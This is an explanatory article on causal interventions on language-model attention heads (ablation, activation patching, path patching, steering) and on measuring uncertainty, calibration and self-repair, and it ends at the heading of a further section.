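# Causal interventions on attention heads for probing uncertainty in language models

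## Attention heads and the different meanings of uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. The text passes through a stack of layers, each containing many attention heads, which are small units that work in parallel. In a causal intervention on attention heads, researchers switch off, replace or rescale the output of chosen heads while the model runs and measure how its answers change. Some use this method to find which parts of a model carry information about how likely its answer is to be right.

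Interest in what large language models can tell about their own knowledge goes back to work at Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models can judge their own answers and predict which questions they will get right. "Uncertainty" had several meanings in that paper and has acquired more since.

### From text to probabilities

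Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and starts with one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to these vectors. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. In each layer, the attention heads add their outputs to it, and then the MLP block adds its own.

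Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. Take the prompt "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? Answer:" and look at the vector at the last colon, from which the model will predict the answer. A head multiplies this vector by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector at every position up to and including the colon by two further matrices, to get a key and a value for each. The dot product of the query with a key gives a matching score for that position, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

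$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{head}(i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $i$ is the current position, $j$ runs over the positions up to and including $i$, $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $W_O$ converts the result to the width of the residual stream. If a head put a weight of 0.7 on "Rosenblatt" and 0.3 on "2010", it would add a 70:30 mixture of the converted values from those two positions to the residual stream at the colon. The MLP block then transforms each position's vector separately.

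*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives equations for the last step. The model normalises the final vector to a standard scale and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. This produces one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

Every component only adds to the residual stream, so Ferrando and colleagues can write a logit as a sum with one term per head, one per MLP block and one for the original token vector. This makes single heads attractive to study. However, the final normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the terms separate exactly only if we hold that number fixed. A head's output is also input to every later layer, so a head with a tiny direct term can still have a large effect on the answer.

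### Five quantities for one question

The Rosenblatt question comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which presents it to models with four numbered options: Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. Option 2 counts as correct. Suppose a model gives the four option numbers probabilities of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.125. These figures and the stated confidence below are invented.

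The entropy of the next-token distribution, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 1.75 bits here, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely options.

Token confidence is the probability of the answer the model gives. The model picks option 3, so its token confidence is 0.5. Entropy can change while token confidence stays the same. If the probabilities were 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the model's token confidence would still be 0.5 whichever of the two leading options it picked, but the entropy would be only 1 bit. For answers of several tokens, researchers multiply the token probabilities, and often take the geometric mean so that long answers do not score low just because of their length.

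The probability that the model knows the answer, which Kadavath and colleagues write as P(IK) for "I know", is about the question rather than any particular answer. They define it as the probability that the model answers correctly when its answer is sampled from its unadjusted probabilities ("temperature 1"). In the example, the true value is 0.25, the share that falls on Sugeno, which is half the token confidence. For open questions, they sampled 30 answers, took the fraction that was correct as the true value, and trained the model to predict that fraction from the question alone. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses the name P(IK) for the sampled fraction itself, calculated from 20 answers.

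Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when asked. In a separate run, Kumaran and colleagues showed each model the question, the options and its earlier answer, and had it choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model in the example might choose the class for 80 to 90 percent. The architecture doesn't force that choice to agree with the 0.5 from the first run.

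Finally, abstention is an action that depends on both a model's confidence and its threshold for answering. A model with a confidence of 0.5 will answer if its threshold is 0.4 and decline if it is 0.6. The wording of the prompt may shift that threshold. Kumaran and colleagues offered a fifth option for declining to answer and warned models in the prompt that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the time, and they left it out of the analysis. This low rate could come from high confidence or a low threshold, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which.

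Token confidence and stated confidence differ greatly in real models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on the same questions, mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean token confidence and 60 to 78 points higher than the share of correct answers. The worst cases were questions with low accuracy and dispersed first-token probabilities on which the model still stated high confidence.

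The size of the disagreement between stated and token confidence depends on the prompt used to measure token confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when computing token confidence. Across five open models and four question sets, average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. A claim that an intervention "lowered the model's confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of confidence was measured and under which prompt.

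### Uncertainty in the question and uncertainty in the model

The older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty applies to all five quantities. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more training would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned or inferred. A model that splits its probability between Sugeno and Tanaka lacks a fact, so its uncertainty is epistemic. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that the same model may also spread its probability widely when a question is ambiguous or its answer has several correct wordings, even if the model isn't missing any knowledge.

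Kadavath and colleagues give an example, which they credit to Owain Evans, of how misleading entropy can be as a measure of what a model knows. In it, a model has to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. Seventy-four of the hundred numbers are composite, so a model that picks at random is right about three times in four and appears to have a P(IK) near 0.75. A model that knows which numbers are composite, and picks evenly among them, is always right. Yet if each number is a single token, its entropy is 6.2 bits, only slightly below the random picker's 6.6. For this reason, some researchers divide entropy into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

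### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if, among all answers given with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size:

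$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

AUROC measures ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Its four correct answers have confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93, and its six wrong ones have 0.95, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.91. Of the 24 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct answer has the higher score in 23 (the exception is 0.93 against 0.95), which gives an AUROC of 0.96. But all ten scores fall in the bin from 0.9 to 1, where the average confidence is 0.94 and the accuracy is 0.40, so the ECE is 0.54. The scores rank the answers almost perfectly but are useless as probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence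 Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which calibration is good but ranking is poor. If the model in this example gave 0.40 every time, its ECE would be zero, but its scores would not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

An improvement in ECE after an intervention may reflect only a rescaling of the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues rescale deliberately, dividing the logits by a constant fitted on 1,000 separate questions to minimise ECE. They treat AUROC as unaffected, which is exactly right when there are two answer options, but with four, the division can change how some questions rank by confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human preference ratings looked badly calibrated, and that dividing the logits by 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

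Kim and Kang's change of prompt affected how confidence ranked the answers as well as its scale. The AUROC of token confidence was 0.568 with the bare question and 0.757 with the original prompt, while that of stated confidence was 0.702 with both. On average, then, stated confidence was better with the bare question and token confidence was better with the original prompt. Their choice of ECE estimator had a much smaller effect. Few calibration figures are published for the best-known models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent model releases and found that none reported calibration.

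### What a model's activations reveal before it answers

The P(IK) experiments of Kadavath and colleagues gave the first substantial results on predicting, before answering, whether a model can answer a question. After their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was trained on trivia questions, its P(IK) separated new trivia questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.864. On Lambada, a passage-completion task, the AUROC fell to 0.606. P(IK) also depended on context. For "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article containing the answer was placed before the question.

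A high P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, might reflect only that a question is easy for everyone. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested this by training two 12-billion-parameter models on different text and comparing their scores on questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave higher scores to the questions it got right than to those the other got right, but only by about 6 points (0.463 against 0.408 for one of them). Most of what P(IK) measured was evidently common to both models.

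Kadavath and colleagues also adjusted the whole model during this training, so their result concerns what a model can learn to predict. Researchers can test what a model already represents by leaving it unchanged and training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question in six open models. They averaged the vectors separately for questions the model later answered correctly and for the rest, then scored new questions by their position along the line between the two averages.

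This probe was trained on trivia but also worked on questions about cities, birth years and simple sums, where it beat the models' stated confidence. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, it was close to guessing. On the trivia questions, a classifier given only the text of the question did slightly better than the probe. The transfer to other subjects is therefore stronger evidence that the probe measures something about the model.

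### Readable information and used information

A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Since components only add to the residual stream, a vector there can carry a quantity that later weights hardly respond to. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on the final layer picked the right answer out of about fifty candidates on 74% of the trials where a model had answered incorrectly.

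Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, studied the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. Their models were small enough to check, with two layers and one head per layer, and had to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the directions it relied on did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the second layer's head from attending to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking a random position. However, further interventions on the head's queries and keys suggested that the directions the probe used do help determine where the head attends, so they may not be entirely unused.

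The contrast is weaker in a full-sized model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B and used a separate network to split the residual stream at layer 20 into directions called features. They then removed some of these features while the model judged statements true or false. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6% of the answers. Removing features to which the model's output was also sensitive flipped 13% to 27%, depending on how many they removed, while removing random features flipped 1%. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the probe-only features flipped 8.5% of the answers and the features that also affected the output flipped 12.2%. The probe-only features therefore had a smaller but still clear effect on the model's answers.

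Attention weights had raised the same problem earlier, when researchers took them to show which tokens a model relied on. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how this interpretation was undermined around 2019 by findings that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions and that deleting the most attended tokens often changed little. Researchers turned to intervention because it directly tests what the model uses. Attention heads suit this method because heads in the same layer compute in parallel, so an experimenter can remove one while the others keep running.

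Probes remain useful alongside interventions, however. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer positions where a probe could recover little about the count, although replacing their activations flipped the model's answer. The replacement showed that those positions affected the answer, but not whether they held the count in a form the probe missed or only passed on an intermediate signal.

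## Ablation, patching and steering: what each can establish

The result of an intervention depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original activation. Let $h(x)$ be the vector that one head adds to the residual stream at one token position when the model runs on prompt $x$. Let $D(x)$ be the logit difference, for example the logit of "sure" minus that of "unsure". Let $D(x \mid h \leftarrow u)$ be the logit difference when the researcher overwrites the head's output with a vector $u$ and recomputes every later component. The effect of the intervention is $D(x \mid h \leftarrow u) - D(x)$.

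Many interventions use two prompts: a clean prompt $x$, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt $x^*$, on which it doesn't.

| Intervention | Prompt | New head output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $x$ | $0$ | Does the score depend on the head writing anything at all? |
| Mean ablation | $x$ | $\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k h(x_k)$ | Does it depend on how the output for this prompt differs from the average? |
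| Resample ablation | $x$ | $h(x')$, with $x'$ a random prompt | Does it depend on the output coming from this prompt? |
| Patching corrupted into clean ("noising") | $x$ | $h(x^*)$ | Does the model need the clean output to keep the behaviour? |
| Patching clean into corrupted ("denoising") | $x^*$ | $h(x)$ | Is the clean output enough to restore the behaviour? |
| Path patching | $x$ | $h(x^*)$, for one receiving component only | Does the effect pass through this connection? |
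| Attention blocking | $x$ | $\big(\sum_{l \ne j} a'_{il} v_l\big) W_O$ | Does the head need information from position $j$? |
| Gating | $x$ | $g\,h(x)$ | How does the score change with the strength of the output? |
| Steering | $x$ | $h(x) + \alpha s$ | Can the direction $s$ push the behaviour? |

### Ways to remove a head

Zero ablation is the simplest choice, but the head may never output zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled for this reason. If a head adds the same vector on every prompt, mean ablation changes nothing, but zero ablation may break the model because later layers rely on that vector. Resample ablation uses the head's real output on another prompt. That output carries information about the other prompt, so researchers average over many draws.

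Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these choices on one scale. They worked mainly with single neurons in MLP blocks and with pairs of statements, one true and one false. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the statement under test, $a'$ on its partner, and $m$ halfway between them, then overwriting it with a value $u$ gives a "dose" of

$$\lambda(u) = \frac{2(m-u)}{a'-a}$$

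The dose is 1 if the neuron keeps its own value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 if it takes the partner's value. Suppose the activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, well beyond the −1 that matches the false statement. Zero ablation of this neuron would therefore reverse the signal and triple its size, rather than just remove it. On another pair of statements, setting the neuron to zero could give a different dose.

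### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, give the example of a clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". One runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run. Zhang and Nanda report the share of the logit difference that the patch restores:

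$$R = \frac{D(x^* \mid h \leftarrow h(x)) - D(x^*)}{D(x) - D(x^*)}$$

Here $D$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". An $R$ of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an $R$ of 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda consider several prompts to pair with "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates those that represent the language. Patching a component that writes the same output on both prompts has no effect, even if the model relies on it heavily. To study uncertainty this way, researchers need two prompts that differ in the model's uncertainty and in as little else as possible.

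### Connections, positions and strengths

Ordinary patching sends a head's new output to every later component, while path patching sends it to only one chosen component. Path patching can therefore distinguish a head that affects the answer only through a later head from one that also affects it directly.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to test whether a whole set of paths accounts for a behaviour. They feed the real prompt to the paths in the set and a different prompt to all the others. If $G(x)$ is the normal output, $G_H(x, x^*)$ the output under hypothesis $H$, and $\delta$ a measure of how far two outputs differ, then

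$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x), G_H(x, x^*))]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\delta(G(x), G(x^*))]}$$

They applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, the paths in the simplest account of these heads explained 28.2% of their effect on the model's loss. Adding paths through more first-layer heads raised the share to 48.6%. So even a well-supported account of what a head does may leave out most of its effect.

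Attention blocking changes what a single head reads. The researcher sets the matching score between the current position $i$ and an earlier position $j$ to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight $a_{ij}$ becomes zero, and every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_{ij})$ (written $a'_{il}$ in the table). For the head that split its attention 70:30 between "Rosenblatt" and "2010", blocking "Rosenblatt" raises the weight on "2010" to 1. A change in the answer could then come from the missing information or from the extra weight on "2010". *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a milder intervention, in which each selected head gives equal weight to every position up to the current one, so it still reads all of them but can no longer favor any.

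A gate $g$ rescales what the head already writes. Setting it to 0 is zero ablation, 1 leaves the head alone, and values above 1 amplify it. A gate therefore can't introduce a direction that was absent from the head's output. Steering with a vector $s$ can, and it changes the output in the same way whether or not the head would ever write anything like $s$. Successful steering shows that later components respond to $s$, but not that the head normally sends them that signal.

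### Why researchers often prefer logit difference

Components add to the logits, so a head that contributes 2 to the logit difference does so regardless of what the other heads contribute, apart from the effect of the final normalisation. Its effect on probability, however, depends on the starting point. With only two possible answers, going from a logit difference of −1 to 1 raises the probability of the answer the head favours from 27% to 73%, while going from 4 to 6 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%. Taking the difference also cancels any contribution that raises both logits equally.

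Measuring the effect of patching by the probability of the right answer can miss heads that make that answer less likely. Zhang and Nanda demonstrated this on indirect object identification, a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found two heads that lower the logit of the right name. On Zhang and Nanda's corrupted prompts, the model gave the right name an average probability of 0.03, so patching in one of these heads could reduce that average by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average effect. One of the two heads changed the probability by −0.022, which missed this threshold, but its effect on logit difference passed it.

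Logit difference can mislead too. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so a patch that damages the model and evens out its probabilities will also raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. Token confidence depends on the logits of all possible answers, so an intervention can lower it by raising the logit of a third answer while leaving the gap between the first two unchanged. It's best to report both logit difference and token confidence in studies of confidence.

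### An example with three heads

Suppose the logit difference for "sure" over "unsure" is the sum of what three heads write, $A + B + C$. On the clean prompt, which carries a signal that the model should be sure, $A = 2$, $B = 0$ and $C = 0.5$. Head B writes 1.5 only if the prompt carries the signal and A's output is missing. On the corrupted prompt, which lacks the signal, $A = B = 0$ and $C$ is still 0.5.

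| Run | A | B | C | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean, A ablated | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Clean, B ablated | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Clean, C ablated | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Clean, A and B ablated | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrupted, clean A patched in | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The ablations here set outputs to zero. Ablating A lowers the score by only 0.5, although A produces the entire 2-point difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Ablating C has the same effect, although C does not respond to the signal. Zero ablation would therefore rank A and C equally. Patching distinguishes them, because patching in A's clean output restores the entire difference ($R = 1$), while patching in C's restores nothing, since C's output is the same on both prompts.

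A is therefore sufficient to restore the behaviour in the corrupted run, but it is not necessary for keeping most of it in the clean run. B looks irrelevant in both single-head tests, because ablating it alone does nothing and patching its clean output into the corrupted run replaces one zero with another. Yet without B, ablating A would have caused a drop of 2 points rather than 0.5. The behaviour requires at least one of the two heads. A small ablation effect is thus weak evidence that a head is unimportant, unless the researcher has also ruled out that another component compensates for its loss.

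Kadem and Zheng point out that a common framework for testing explanations of a model assumes that removing one component has the same effect whatever other components are present. That assumption fails in the example and often in real models. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL gave a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. The effect of a block of layers therefore can't simply be divided among the layers in it.

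Heimersheim and Nanda compare such cases to logic gates. A and B resemble an OR gate, in which either input is enough. Copying either one's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the output, while corrupting either one alone does little. B fits this pattern only if the copied value is its active output of 1.5, which appears when A is missing. An AND gate needs both inputs, so restoring one at a time does nothing, but corrupting either breaks the behaviour. Patching in both directions is therefore worth the extra computation.

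"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning here. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Copying the neuron's clean activation into a run on random words is enough to restore "Prize", because that activation already includes the effect of the head's copying. The patch shows that the information is available at the neuron, but earlier components may have done most of the computation that produced it.

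### Self-repair

Head B is an invented example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a real backup head in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. The head's direct contribution to the right answer was only 0.07 in the intact model, but rose to 0.21 once the main heads that copy the name were removed. It already attended strongly to the right name in the intact model, with a weight of 0.29. Attention patterns can therefore suggest candidate backup heads that single ablations would miss.

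McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair by ablating whole attention layers rather than single heads in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For 1,209 factual prompts, they calculated each layer's direct effect, meaning how much its output adds to the logit of the leading answer if all other outputs stay fixed. They then ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with activations from other prompts, and recalculated the later layers' direct effects.

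In some cases a later attention layer partly compensated for the ablation. In others the main response came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer and lowered it less after the ablation. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout does not explain the effect.

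Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is missing and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. For head A in the example with three heads, the same calculation on the logit difference gives 1.5.

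Many later heads in several model families showed self-repair, but its size varied widely from token to token. For some tokens, the compensation was larger than the original effect, so the model did better without the head. An average figure such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct the result of a particular ablation.

Part of this compensation comes from the final normalisation rather than from any other head or MLP block. If ablating a head shortens the residual stream, the number that the normalisation divides by falls from $S$ to $S'$, and all that remains counts for more. For a head that acts only on the final residual stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

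$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the correct token's logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 rather than 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. Among the tokens where one Pythia-160M head had its largest direct effect, the ratio was above 1 for 91% with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

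This matters for research on confidence because multiplying all logits by 1.02 sharpens the whole distribution slightly, just as lowering the temperature does. Ablating a head can therefore raise token confidence even if the head carries no information about how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers can check for this by repeating the ablation with the normalisation factor fixed at its clean value. To measure how much other components compensate, they can also fix those components' outputs, or ablate the suspected backups together with the head.

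Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. In their account, many of the components that seem to compensate were already working against the signal before the ablation, and removing the signal merely removes what they respond to. They call these components counterweights. If $E_r(\lambda)$ is the contribution of component $r$ when a chosen neuron has the dose $\lambda$, they predict a straight line:

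$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ for a counterweight. Head B would behave differently if it were a true switch. Its output would stay at zero until A's signal had fallen to some level, and then rise. One ablation can't distinguish these two accounts, but a series of partial doses can. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three doses and used them to predict others in between. They explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Of 81 components that could respond, 52 were counterweights and 16 moved with the signal.

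Ahmad and colleagues picked these 81 components for their effect on words about truth and falsity, so they are not a random sample. The lines also hold only between the natural values for true and false statements. On the sentences with John and Mary, seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small followed the same rule. There is good evidence that fixed opposition explains some self-repair, though probably not every case that researchers have called self-repair.

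*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests a less direct mechanism for some heads. It compares fully ablating retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, with removing their output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full ablation but not after the narrower removal. Their response must therefore depend on something besides the missing direct input, such as changes in components between them and the retrieval heads.

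### Activations outside the normal range

A model's response to an activation that never occurs naturally may reveal little about how the model normally works. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Symmetric token replacement replaces key tokens with similar ones, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". Gaussian noise corruption adds large random numbers to the vectors of the key tokens.

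On the task with John and Mary, the heads that copy the right name gave it an average attention weight of 0.58 in clean runs. After token replacement, the two names swapped roles in the attention pattern, which was otherwise unchanged. With Gaussian noise instead, the heads split their attention between the names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads brought back the full logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently damaged more than the information about which name was right.

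The choice between Gaussian noise and token replacement also affected a well-known result about MLP blocks. Patching groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak for factual recall around layer 16 with noise, but the peak largely disappeared with token replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, token replacement gave the more concentrated result, so noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks.

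*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also found unusual activations across a wide range of other methods, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature by up to 15. It distinguishes harmless divergence, which leaves the model's behaviour unaffected, from pernicious divergence, which triggers a mechanism the model would not normally use. Unusual activations are therefore a reason to doubt a result, but they do not prove it wrong.

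Researchers can measure that distance. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) records a component's activations on normal prompts, calculates their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and scores a patched activation $a$ by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$\sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

which counts a deviation for more if the component rarely varies in that direction. By default, the library flags distances above 2. That number needs some care, because normally distributed activations with 64 dimensions typically lie about 8 units from their mean. Unless one rescales the distance for the number of dimensions, it is safer to compare it with the distances of natural activations from new prompts. The library then labels a flagged activation as pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. But a large effect could also be a genuine one,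 so the label only tells researchers which patches to examine further.

### Corruptions that change more than intended

A corrupted prompt can read naturally and still change the wrong thing. In the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", and their method found one of the three heads that copy the right name. When they instead changed the values of the first "John" and of "Mary", almost every version of the method found all three. Both results are valid, because changing the second "John" alters which name is right, while changing the other two alters the names themselves, and different heads handle each kind of information.

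Suppose a researcher replaces a famous person's name with an invented one to make the model unsure. The invented name is also rarer and may contain more tokens. If patching a head restores "sure", the head might be responding to any of these differences. The researcher can check this by using several corruptions that all remove the model's knowledge but otherwise differ, such as real but obscure names of the same length. A head that matters under only one of them probably tracks something other than confidence.

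Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest another check for questions such as "Which animal is bigger?" A component may favour an animal because its name is common. If the dataset also includes the same pairs with "smaller", this preference helps on one question and hurts on the other, so it cancels out in the average. An experiment on stated confidence could swap the order or the labels of the "sure" and "unsure" options in the same way. However, averaging can also cancel genuine effects that have opposite signs.

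### Steering by a route the model does not use

Steering can produce a behaviour through a part of the model that otherwise plays no role in it. For example, suppose a head writes two numbers, $(p, q)$. The first, $p$, is 1 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted prompts, but no later component uses it. The second, $q$, is always 0, although later components would respond if it changed.

Patching only the output's component along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from the clean run into the corrupted run adds $(1,1)$ to $(-1,0)$, giving $(0,1)$. The model's answer changes because $q$ has changed, even though neither number normally affects the answer. Patching the head's whole output gives $(1,0)$ and does not change the answer, so comparing the two patches reveals the problem.

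Adding a steering vector along $q$ would also change the answer. Researchers who search for the vector that best produces a behaviour could easily find this one. They would not find it by subtracting the average activation on unsure prompts from the average on sure ones, because $q$ is the same on both.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching part of an activation can succeed through such a dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice. The paper adds artificial pathways to a real model to test ways of detecting the problem. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so it is known in advance which interventions succeed by the wrong mechanism.

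Researchers can run several simpler checks on an ordinary model, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. They can measure how far natural activations vary along the steering direction and keep $\alpha$ within that range. They can remove the direction on ordinary prompts and see whether the behaviour weakens. They can also use path patching to test whether the steering effect passes through the same later components as the natural behaviour. If adding a vector makes a model output "unsure" but removing the same direction never makes its answers more confident, the vector can control the behaviour but is poor evidence of a natural uncertainty signal.

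Side effects are also worth checking, because a vector that suppresses confident answers everywhere may just be damaging the model. *PatchBench* (2026) tests for side effects in four steering methods, which it calls activation patching. It takes 50 prompts on which each model failed, generates similar prompts for each one, and also runs MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. In a comparable test for confidence, the similar prompts would be questions the model reliably answers correctly and on which its confidence should not change.

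### Finding a site and changing a behaviour

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the seemingly reasonable assumption that a model should be edited where patching has located the information. They studied MLP layers in GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For 652 facts that the model predicted correctly, they added noise to the subject of the sentence and measured how far restoring each group of five MLP layers brought back the right answer. They then applied ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix, at various layers to replace each fact with a false one.

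Localisation was a poor guide to editing, since edits did not generally work best where restoring the layers had the largest effect. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most layers. Across all edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8%.

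These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation among the other layers for patching to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average in these tests, and the patching effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points, so the high success rate doesn't fully explain the gap between localisation and editing.

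Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that has built up over many others. Their experiments changed the weights of MLP layers, so they do not show how often this happens with the outputs of attention heads, but the same reasoning applies. A head may be a poor place to correct overconfidence even if patching it changes the balance between "sure" and "unsure", and a successful correction at a head does not prove that the model normally represents confidence there. To test whether patching effects predict where a correction works, one has to apply the same correction at many heads, including those with small patching effects.

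## How heads and layers are chosen for intervention

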